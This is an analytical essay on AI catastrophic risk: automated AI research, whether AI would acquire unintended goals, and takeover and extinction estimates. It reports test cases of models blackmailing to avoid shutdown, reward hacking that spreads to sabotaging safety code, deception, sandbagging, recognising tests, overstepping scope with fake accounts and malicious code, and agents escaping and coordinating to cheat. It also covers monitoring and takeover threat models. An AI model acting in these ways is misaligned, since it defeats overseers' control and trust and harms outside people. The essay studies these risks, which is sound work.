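The data-centre forecast is the most directly relevant to the loop, because computing power is one of the inputs in the growth equation. Growth from 36 to 92 gigawatts in six years is a doubling about every four and a half years. Computing power for AI could grow much faster, because chips become more energy-efficient each year and AI takes a larger share of the capacity. If those gains slowed, AI research would depend more on software, and it would matter more whether r was above 1.

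### Measurements inside AI companies

OpenAI and METR have since begun to measure how much research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that AI agents completed an average of 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, but their success varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

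The 46% is a success rate on tasks of one length that researchers had chosen to hand over, so it should not be used in the growth equation as f, the share of research that AI does. Using it that way would imply that human labour per remaining task rose from 1.3 times its original level in March to 1.85 times in October. The success rate leaves out the tasks researchers kept for themselves, and their choice of what to hand over can shift from month to month. Even if the agents stay the same, the rate will rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, and fall if they delegate more ambitious tasks.

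In OpenAI's September figures, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but very little of the text they produced was high-level planning. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

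A feedback loop has three links, and these measurements bear mainly on one of them:

| Link | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Directly measured at OpenAI, for the tasks that researchers delegate |
| The extra research speeds up AI progress | METR's estimate for Anthropic, with a wide range |
| The faster progress more than makes up for the growing difficulty | No direct measurement |

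METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to testing the loop as a whole. METR found that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate and, in Mowshowitz's summary, attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. It saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This doesn't refute Thorstad, because he grants that research often keeps up its pace or speeds up early on, and because a bottleneck can stay hidden until the work that masked it is gone.

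A doubling of research speed doesn't show whether r is above or below the threshold of 1, because while people still do some of the tasks, research gets faster in either case as AI takes on a larger share. With α at 0.6, research goes twice as fast once AI does 68% of the tasks, and handing over the remaining 32% would speed it up further in both cases. r matters mainly once AI does all the tasks, when further acceleration has to come from better AI researchers.

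Companies could estimate the returns earlier by tracking how much labour and computing power each doubling of software efficiency takes. If these amounts rise steeply, β is high and a software runaway is unlikely. Companies would have to vary the two inputs separately, for example by giving some teams more agents and others more chips. If a company doubles both at the same time, it can't tell from its total spending which of them produced the gain.

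The people with access to such data haven't published a probability of a runaway. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress. It describes "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research.

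## Whether advanced AI would have goals its makers did not intend

Faster research would bring more capable systems sooner, but it wouldn't determine what those systems tried to do. Forecasters can extend trends in time horizons or revenue, but they have nothing comparable for goals. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

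An AI's goals are hard to observe. An AI that reports its own mistakes may care about honesty, may have learned that honest reports earn higher scores, or may be cooperating until it has more power. In most tests it would behave the same way in all three cases, which is partly why Carlsmith found it so hard to judge how difficult alignment is.

Future systems may also differ in kind from those researchers can test today, since developers may train them mainly on long, unsupervised projects and give them much more power. Theory doesn't make up for the missing evidence about such systems, because neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence predicts which final goals training will produce.

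### Six hypotheses about one imagined system

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, considers what goals a fictional AI system called Agent-3 would have. Agent-3 does the work of human research engineers ten times faster and more cheaply, and one company runs 200,000 copies. The company trains it on games, programming problems, computer tasks and logs of real research, with almost entirely automated scoring. A document called the Spec sets out how it should behave.

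Kokotajlo defines goals by behaviour. Agent-3 has a goal if we can predict what it does in the situations it normally meets by assuming that it pursues that goal. In very unfamiliar situations, it might abandon the goal and still act competently.

The developers turn their intentions into the Spec, graders use the Spec to assign scores, and training changes Agent-3 according to those scores. Agent-3 could end up with goals that match the developers' intentions, the Spec, the scores, or none of these.

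An advanced AI might follow the Spec, the document that sets out how its makers want it to behave. Graders compare its behaviour with the Spec, and training strengthens whatever they approve. Good evidence that it does follow the Spec would be an AI that kept to it even where breaking it would have earned a higher score. The main objection is that training responds to the scores rather than the Spec itself, so if graders reward answers that only look honest, each reward pushes the AI away from the Spec.

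Agent-3 might instead follow its developers' intentions, even where the Spec departs from them. Long rulebooks have gaps and unintended consequences, as legal codes do, and an AI that could do research would understand what the rules were for. To test for this, researchers could look for cases in which it broke the letter of the Spec to do what the developers wanted. But Agent-3 could understand the developers' intentions without adopting them. Hundreds of employees may also intend different things, and the graders work from the Spec.

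Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is that the AI adopts an unintended version of the Spec, its developer's written rules, or of the developer's intentions. Some rules are easier to train than others, because a grader can check whether a task is finished more easily than whether the AI was honest about it. A duty to refuse unethical work is also harder to train than a rule against threatening users, because refusals lower the AI's helpfulness score and avoiding threats never does. Training can also change how the AI interprets a rule. If the Spec tells Agent-3 to serve humanity, it might start to consider whether humanity would be better off with slower AI development. Considering this takes time away from its tasks, so training favours the convenient belief that the work is fine.

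If this hypothesis is right, rules that are easy to check will last, while the others loosen. The objection is that an AI that had already drifted from the Spec might have no reason to keep thinking in the Spec's terms.

An AI might also learn to pursue reward itself. An AI that aims directly at a high score will sometimes outscore one that aims at anything else, and training will then strengthen that aim. Developers could expose such an AI with a honeypot, a staged situation in which breaking the Spec would obviously earn a high score. But conflicts between the Spec and the score may be too rare in training to matter. The brain's reward system shapes what people learn, yet most people aren't obsessed with it.

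Agent-3 could also learn to pursue a proxy, something that went along with high scores in training. In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. When they moved the cheese, the network went to the top-right corner instead. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had produced the same behaviour in training. A general agent's proxies might include knowledge or resources, which are useful for nearly every task. An AI that collected them even when they didn't help would be evidence for this. However, the intended goals are also good proxies for a high score, and nobody can yet predict which of several proxies a network will learn.

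The last group covers everything else. An AI trained on internet text might play a character from science fiction, reason its way to its own ideology, or discover an objective morality. In one early result that supports the idea about characters, training a model on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) made it more likely to cheat. But for most specific goals in this group, it is hard to explain why training would produce them, and later training might erase the text's influence.

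Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, guessed how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour:

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including resources and power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
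| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to 260%, 250% and 250%, so each forecaster expected about two and a half kinds of goal to be prominent at once. None of the figures is a probability that the AI is dangerously misaligned, because an AI could mostly follow the Spec and also hoard computing power, or have an "other" goal that was harmless. Kokotajlo also thought reward was ten times as likely to be a prominent goal as Larsen did, although they had worked on the same scenario.

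All three forecasters gave at least an 80% chance that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different circumstances. For example, it might follow the Spec in the 5% of cases where the rules were explicit and seek high scores in the rest. A test with explicit rules would then fail to reveal the score-seeking.

Kokotajlo's account of how an AI could develop unintended goals depends on the order of its training. Pretraining teaches a model to play many roles, and training it to follow instructions then fixes one role, probably close to the intended one. Long training on autonomous tasks later distorts that role. When a principle gets in the way of a high score, the AI might drop it, reinterpret it, learn not to think about it, or change its beliefs so that the principle no longer seems to apply. The original goals might also survive because training does not find a set that scores better.

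### What models have done in tests

In June 2025 Anthropic researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the AI down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so these rates don't predict how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use.

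Later that year, Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it in real programming environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways, including trying to sabotage the code of a safety-research project in 12% of runs. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. This suggests its bad behaviour depended partly on what cheating implied about the character it was playing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes such "misaligned personas" as the main problem of this kind that developers have had to deal with in practice.

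Training can also reduce misbehaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that they had trained the o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking restrictions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike those used in training. But the model often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers showed that this recognition made covert actions rarer, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better goals.

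Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test from the same year in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected outside people or organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate for this challenge could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

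According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model pressed a real developer to accept malicious code, and did so through fake accounts. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models realised they were being tested.

Much larger searches have found few serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed relevant, and found no other case as severe.

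In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything, so dividing four by that total would not give the rate of misalignment. The four cases are also ambiguous evidence about goals, because Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A misconfiguration can't explain the AISI case, although Mythos 5 might still have misjudged what was real.

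### From a measured rate to a probability

The 21% in AISI's test isn't a 21% chance that a later system will have misaligned goals. Getting from one to the other takes at least four assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The behaviour came from an unintended goal | The AI misunderstood its instructions or thought its targets were simulated |
| The test resembles the situations that matter | Researchers look for situations that provoke misbehaviour, but can't safely give an AI the chance to seize real power |
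| The AI would behave the same way outside a test | It recognises tests and behaves better in them |
| The later system will have similar goals | New training methods or greater ability change them |

If the AI misunderstood its instructions, the measured rate overstates the problem. If it recognises tests, the rate understates it.

The rate at which an AI misbehaves per task is also different from the probability that it has a certain goal. Suppose an AI has a dangerous goal that affects its behaviour in only one task in a million. A test of a thousand tasks would almost certainly find no incidents, but a company that ran ten million tasks a day would have about ten a day. Conversely, an AI that cheats on a fifth of its tasks may have no goal beyond finishing them.

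Good test results are just as hard to interpret. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this problem with the system card for Claude 4 Opus, the document in which Anthropic reported its tests. The writer doubted that the model was deceptive, but thought that a deceptive model might have produced the same results.

A good result on an alignment test is less reassuring the more often a dangerous system would also get one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new system has dangerous goals, and that a safe system passes the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the new system is dangerous to about 8%. If a dangerous system can usually tell when it is being tested and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 29%.

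### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to make such an argument about real systems. It covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model as they stood on July 15. The report claims that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat Anthropic's oversight. It also claims that the known forms of misalignment would do little harm and that severe hidden misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.

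The claim about covert capabilities supports much of the rest of the argument. Anthropic has seen no sign of a severely misaligned model secretly working against it, and treats this as evidence that no such model exists. That inference is sound only while models are too weak to hide what they are doing. The report lists several ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their capabilities or propensities might change suddenly with scale. When the report came out, Anthropic had not yet examined the transcripts from the AISI incident.

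According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

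Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report also made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's reason matters more for later systems than its rating does. In this table of invented numbers, two AIs pose the same risk today for different reasons:

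| | Limited ability | Good goals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dangerous goals | 20% | 0.4% |
| Chance that it could cause a catastrophe if safeguards failed | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 50% | 50% |
| Risk today | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk once it certainly has the ability | 10% | 0.2% |

As ability grows, the risk from the AI in the left-hand column rises a hundredfold with no change in its goals or safeguards, while the risk from the other AI doubles. METR's finding resembles the case in the left-hand column, so it will stop holding once capabilities improve enough. In practice the other rows could change as well, since a more capable AI may be better at defeating safeguards.

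AI capabilities can improve considerably during a review. More than three months passed between July 15 and the publication of METR's review. If time horizons double every four to seven months, they would have grown by between about a third and three quarters in that time. Nobody knows how much that growth would increase the ability to cause a catastrophe, but a finding about the models available in July is weak evidence about those available in October.

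The argument from limited ability also requires measuring the limit. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on information from Anthropic. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that July's models had already crossed their early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

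An earlier review had a different weakness. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But an early version of Opus 4.6 had been responsible for one of Anthropic's four break-ins in January, which Anthropic didn't discover until August. It happened during a test rather than in public use, but it shows that there may be no known incidents because nobody has looked for them.

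Anthropic has also made mistakes that weaken the evidence. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that the company disclosed, including letting graders' scores influence models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. A model trained that way may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable, and monitors that read it would then miss more problems.

If a finding of low risk can become outdated this quickly, companies need to repeat the assessment. METR (2026) favours periodic reviews of a whole company over a single check when it releases a model. Such reviews would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the second model in Anthropic's report.

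### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests can still detect important problems. On September 28, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

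GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a more advanced model can behave worse than its predecessors, so forecasters can't assume that alignment improves with each generation. It also shows that the public record consists mostly of models that passed, so outsiders would underestimate how often training produces models that don't.

The test results don't show which goals the model had, because an AI that wanted high scores and an AI with a hidden plan would both have a reason to deceive their graders. If a company responds to a failure by training the model until it passes, the pass is weaker evidence than passing the first time would have been. Cotra similarly argues that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has taught models to game alignment benchmarks in general.

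### The optimists' case

Bentham's Bulldog gives a 70% chance that ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment, and this view has some support. Pretraining on human writing gives a model a detailed concept of good behaviour, so developers can write down principles and train the model towards a concept it already has instead of defining goodness from nothing. This has worked better than some researchers expected. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* grants that training on prediction alone has so far produced predictors, not agents with goals of their own, even in much larger models.

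Kokotajlo replies that a model can understand what people want without having the same goals. The long training on autonomous tasks also comes after pretraining and rewards results. Human writing has drawbacks as well as benefits, since it includes many stories about AI that turns on its makers.

Optimists also point out that most known misbehaviour looks like excessive eagerness to finish a task. Anthropic interprets its own models' misalignment roughly this way. If models don't conspire, developers can use some of them to monitor others. The agents that broke loose inside OpenAI weaken this argument, because they coordinated to cheat and acquire resources. Eagerness to finish a task could also become dangerous in a system able to remove anyone who got in its way.

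Researchers can study a model's internal activity as well as its behavior. Simple programs called probes, which read this activity, have been very good at detecting deception in "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when they met a certain trigger. But goals that arise by accident may leave a less distinct trace than goals that researchers planted.

Perhaps the optimists' best point is that developers don't have to succeed at the first attempt. They found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults before releasing it, and can correct the next model. This works for failures that people notice and survive, but is much less reassuring about a system that can hide its failures. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk even now.

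### What would separate the two sides

Optimists and pessimists make different predictions about several experiments that researchers could run on existing models:

| Experiment | Result that would favour the optimists | Result that would favour the pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress a model's recognition that it is in a test | It still behaves well | Misbehaviour returns |
| Compare a model before and after long training on autonomous tasks | Its principles stay the same | It reinterprets or drops the ones that lower its scores |
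| Make the Spec, the score and the developers' intentions conflict | It follows the Spec or the intentions | It pursues the score or something else |
| Have one team plant hidden goals and another try to find them | The searchers keep succeeding as models improve | They fail more often with more capable models |

Suppressing recognition would help settle the dispute between Anthropic and AISI over why newer Claude models behaved better. Searching for planted goals would let researchers estimate how often a dangerous system passes, which is the number that accounted for the difference between 8% and 29%. That estimate would be more useful if the planted goals resembled ones that training produces by itself.

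Repeating the experiments on each new model would help forecasters see whether the searchers' success rate was falling, and how quickly. Extending that trend to superintelligence would still assume that nothing important changes when an AI no longer needs human approval.

Outsiders would also have to see the results. Cotra wants companies and evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check how they reached their conclusions. METR's October review shows why this is needed, because METR changed its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the public couldn't see.

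## Whether a misaligned AI would take control and kill everyone

An AI with goals nobody intended can't kill everyone unless it first defeats or evades the people who would stop it. Even then, it might leave people alive. Whether it can take control depends on its abilities and on how well people defend themselves. If it does, people's survival depends mostly on the AI's goals and on how much keeping them alive would interfere with those goals.

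### What a takeover would require

According to Scribner, an AI could take over only if it were much better than today's systems at planning over long periods without supervision, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Scribner adds that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged existing systems incapable of making humanity lose control. That was in February, before the OpenAI agents escaped, but in October METR still thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low because their capabilities were limited.

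Ability alone wouldn't be enough. Sienicki and Sienicki add autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, meaning that an AI would usually have to act without approval at each step, reach systems that matter, keep going for long enough and adapt when people fought back. Not every disaster needs all of these, since a model that only writes text could cause harm through people who follow its advice. But the same model can be dangerous in one setting and fairly harmless in another, such as one where it can read a database but not alter it.

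People decide how much autonomy and access to give an AI, so most routes to takeover also involve human failures. Testers might miss a dangerous ability because models sometimes underperform in tests, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "sandbagging". A company might shorten its testing to keep up with a competitor, and governments might not learn what the company had found. Once an AI misbehaved, people would have to notice, then coordinate to contain and stop it while they still could. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can keep its engineers and equipment but lose the ability to get them where they are needed. For instance, if communications fail, repairing the communications network takes longer.

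Nobody has measured how likely such a sequence is. Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that serious failures would grow enough to permanently disempower humanity, and the superforecasters estimated 5%. Lawfare lists whether a takeover would succeed among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't settle.

### What history suggests

Another way to estimate the risk is to count what happened in comparable cases. In 2023 the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this for superhuman AGI. For each reference class he estimated how often events of that kind cause extinction, what share of resources the newcomer ends up controlling, or both. These are his estimates for a fifty-year period, with weighted averages in brackets:

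| Reference class | Extinction | Share of resources under AI control |
|---|---|---|
| A species much cleverer or more capable than those around it | 0–67% (6.7%) | Near 0–50% (6%) |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0–0.06% (0.005%) | – |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6–6.3% (3.9%) | 1.3–18% (14%) |
| Existing AI systems | 0–0.1% (0.07%) | 34–69% (31%) |
| Defective products | Near 0–59% (2.3%) | – |
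| Governments and corporations | – | 4.7–50% (20%) |

The 31% must come from a mistake or from weights that don't add up to one, since an average can't be lower than the lowest value averaged.

Freitas-Groff's results depend heavily on how he defined each class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. But as far as he knows, no other great ape has wiped out a species, so he also divides the 50% by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6.25%. Dividing the 50% instead by the roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. The estimate changes by a factor of about 450 depending on whether superhuman AI is more like humans or like a typical primate.

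No invention has caused human extinction, so he uses a statistical rule. If n threatening inventions have not killed everyone, the rule gives the next one a 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) chance of doing so. Seven inventions would give about 6%, and eighty would give about 0.6%. The answer depends on whether one counts broad categories of invention or individual inventions.

Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and got estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%. His estimates of the chance of AI controlling the resources people now have ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages from 16% to 26%.

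The estimate for control came out far higher than the one for extinction, partly because newcomers often gain control without killing anyone. Governments, for example, control a large share of national income but don't exterminate their citizens. The reference classes for extinction include asteroids and past inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity. The control estimate also includes partial control, so an AI that controls a quarter of the world's resources counts as 25%, whereas extinction is all or nothing. That control doesn't have to be hostile, and Freitas-Groff notes that it could even increase human potential. His 16–26% is therefore not the probability of a misaligned takeover.

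Dividing one result by the other does not give the chance of extinction given a takeover, because the two calculations use different classes and one of them measures a share. The division would give about 24% with his arithmetic averages and about 0.1% with his geometric averages, which are more sensitive to tiny values.

Freitas-Groff offers his ranges as a starting point. He thinks the estimate based on other species could be too low, because superhuman AI might improve itself, or too high, because people design it. He answers the charge that anyone can pick a convenient reference class by saying that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison an estimate relies on. The more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

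### Whether an AI could kill every last person

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how he and two RAND colleagues investigated whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. They began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for any scenario to be a conclusive extinction threat.

They found that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They thought a combination of diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. An AI could also make Earth uninhabitable with greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. They concluded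 that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help and to hide what it was doing, and could carry on without human support.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to kill everyone. Historical genocides also show that killing a population one controls doesn't require advanced technology. This is a good reply, because a remote community that has isolated itself is an obstacle to an AI that must win quickly, but hardly to one that already rules the world. Vermeer's obstacles are therefore mostly reasons to doubt that a takeover would succeed. If it did, whether humans went extinct would depend much more on the AI's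 motives than on its abilities.

An AI that had taken control could cause human extinction as a side effect of something else it was doing.

### How Greenblatt gets to 25%

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* assumes that a takeover has happened. He doesn't count cases where AIs gain power through deals with people and largely honour those deals. He defines extinction as every human dying because of the takeover within 300 years, and he counts a person as dead if an AI changes them into a very different person without their informed consent.

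He puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, and it has three parts:

| Cause | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| An active wish to kill people or do something equivalent | 4% |
| Total | 24% |

The 5% applies only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, so it adds about 4 percentage points. The exact sum matters little because Greenblatt describes these as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject.

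Industrial expansion means the AIs build factories, power plants and computers on an enormous scale. They might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials, and people would die unless the AIs protected them. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to protect people, and a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that people are safe from the expansion is then 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%.

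He adjusts this figure twice. He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is much stronger, which lowers the 20% to 15% and raises the result to 72%. He also thinks some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

A weaker AI would have more reason to kill people during a takeover, because it would find it harder to win while they could still resist. But an AI might do better by keeping human allies, at least for a while. Failed takeover attempts could also be deadly. Greenblatt guesses that if the AI's expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover kills 25% of people on average.

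In the later discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he defended this by pointing out that human coups usually kill a small share of the population. He also guessed that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of all people. A commenter objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not. That weakens the comparison, but coup leaders also limit killing because it provokes resistance, and this reason would still apply to an AI that could lose.

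Active motives for killing people contribute least to the risk of many deaths. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it might end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt expects most AIs to give up such specific preferences on reflection, and puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8%.

To get the expected share of deaths, he combines the 25% chance that everyone dies with the other 75%, in which about 35% of people die on average:

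0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

He later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. If this 25% is for industrial expansion alone, like the 15% it seems to replace, his total for all three causes would be about a third.

### The cost of sparing people

Greenblatt is optimistic because he thinks an AI could keep people alive using very little of its resources. The AI might have to slow its expansion while it moved them into shelters, probably for less than a month and very likely for less than a year. Galaxies drift beyond reach over billions of years, so he estimates that such a short delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually use by well under a billionth. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might take only a trillionth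 of those resources.

A very small motive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare people. It might come from the AI's own preferences or from trade, if some other civilisation would reward the AI for doing so. Greenblatt includes acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. He guessed, in reply to a commenter, that 60% of his case relied on trade, though nobody has ever observed a possible trading partner.

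He describes three situations in which a slight motive would fail:

- The AI is so impatient that even a month's delay matters to it. Such an AI would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal.
- Several AIs are in an industrial race and can't agree to slow down, so any that stopped to protect people would lose a large share of the resources to its rivals.
- The AI would like to spare people but never gets round to it. Human organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, however cheap.

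Another objection is that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cared slightly about people might care more about what else it could do with that galaxy. One commenter compared this with a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources, however rich it became.

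His answer makes the argument valid but requires a stronger premise. An AI trained on human writing would plausibly prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but it is less clear that it would give up a galaxy for them. The rest of the calculation depends on whether it would. Another commenter put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% and keeping his 20% would leave only about a 10% chance that people are safe from industrial expansion.

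### Soares and Christiano on indifference

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives reasons an AI that is completely indifferent to people might still kill them. It could take the energy in the biosphere as well as the sun's. If it enclosed the sun to capture all its light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than watching them forever.

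He responds to the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by noting that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are alive because some people like them. An AI would likewise spare people if it liked having them around, but he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether.

Christiano, who estimated in 2023 that most people would die in half of all AI takeovers, replied that Soares should have compared the amounts of resources involved. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more on all sorts of causes, including gods they are fairly sure don't exist. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival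 would decide whether an AI killed everyone.

He thought people were more likely to die for other reasons. AIs at war with one another might grab resources because a few days' advantage could decide who won, and he considered this the most likely cause. A weak AI might kill people to carry out a threat or to make sure it won. Or an AI might want to do something incompatible with human life, such as turn the Earth into a giant data centre.

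Soares didn't expect long wars between AIs, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care about something resembling humans, but expected such an AI to replace humans with an optimised imitation, which he counts as killing them. He also said he wasn't highly confident that humanity would die out completely, because it might survive in some small way, perhaps in an alien zoo.

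They disagree more about whether an AI would be indifferent than about what an indifferent AI would do. Soares says his post doesn't try to establish that an AI would be indifferent. His point about rival superintelligences does apply to an AI that cares slightly, but it is weak if that AI has overwhelming power. As another commenter noted, such an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using a trivial share of its resources.

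In a fast takeoff, a single AI that pulled far ahead could take control without killing many people, and could lose little by sparing them afterwards. A slower takeoff with several competing AIs gives people more time to respond, but a takeover would then be more likely to involve war, threats and an industrial race.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, another writer on the subject, thinks that outcomes in which about half of humanity dies are unlikely. Across all futures with superintelligence, he gives these probabilities:

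| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction survives in something like a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |

He argues that people would fight rather than wait while the oceans boiled, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Societies also have defences that limit deaths until they suddenly fail. Hospitals limit deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

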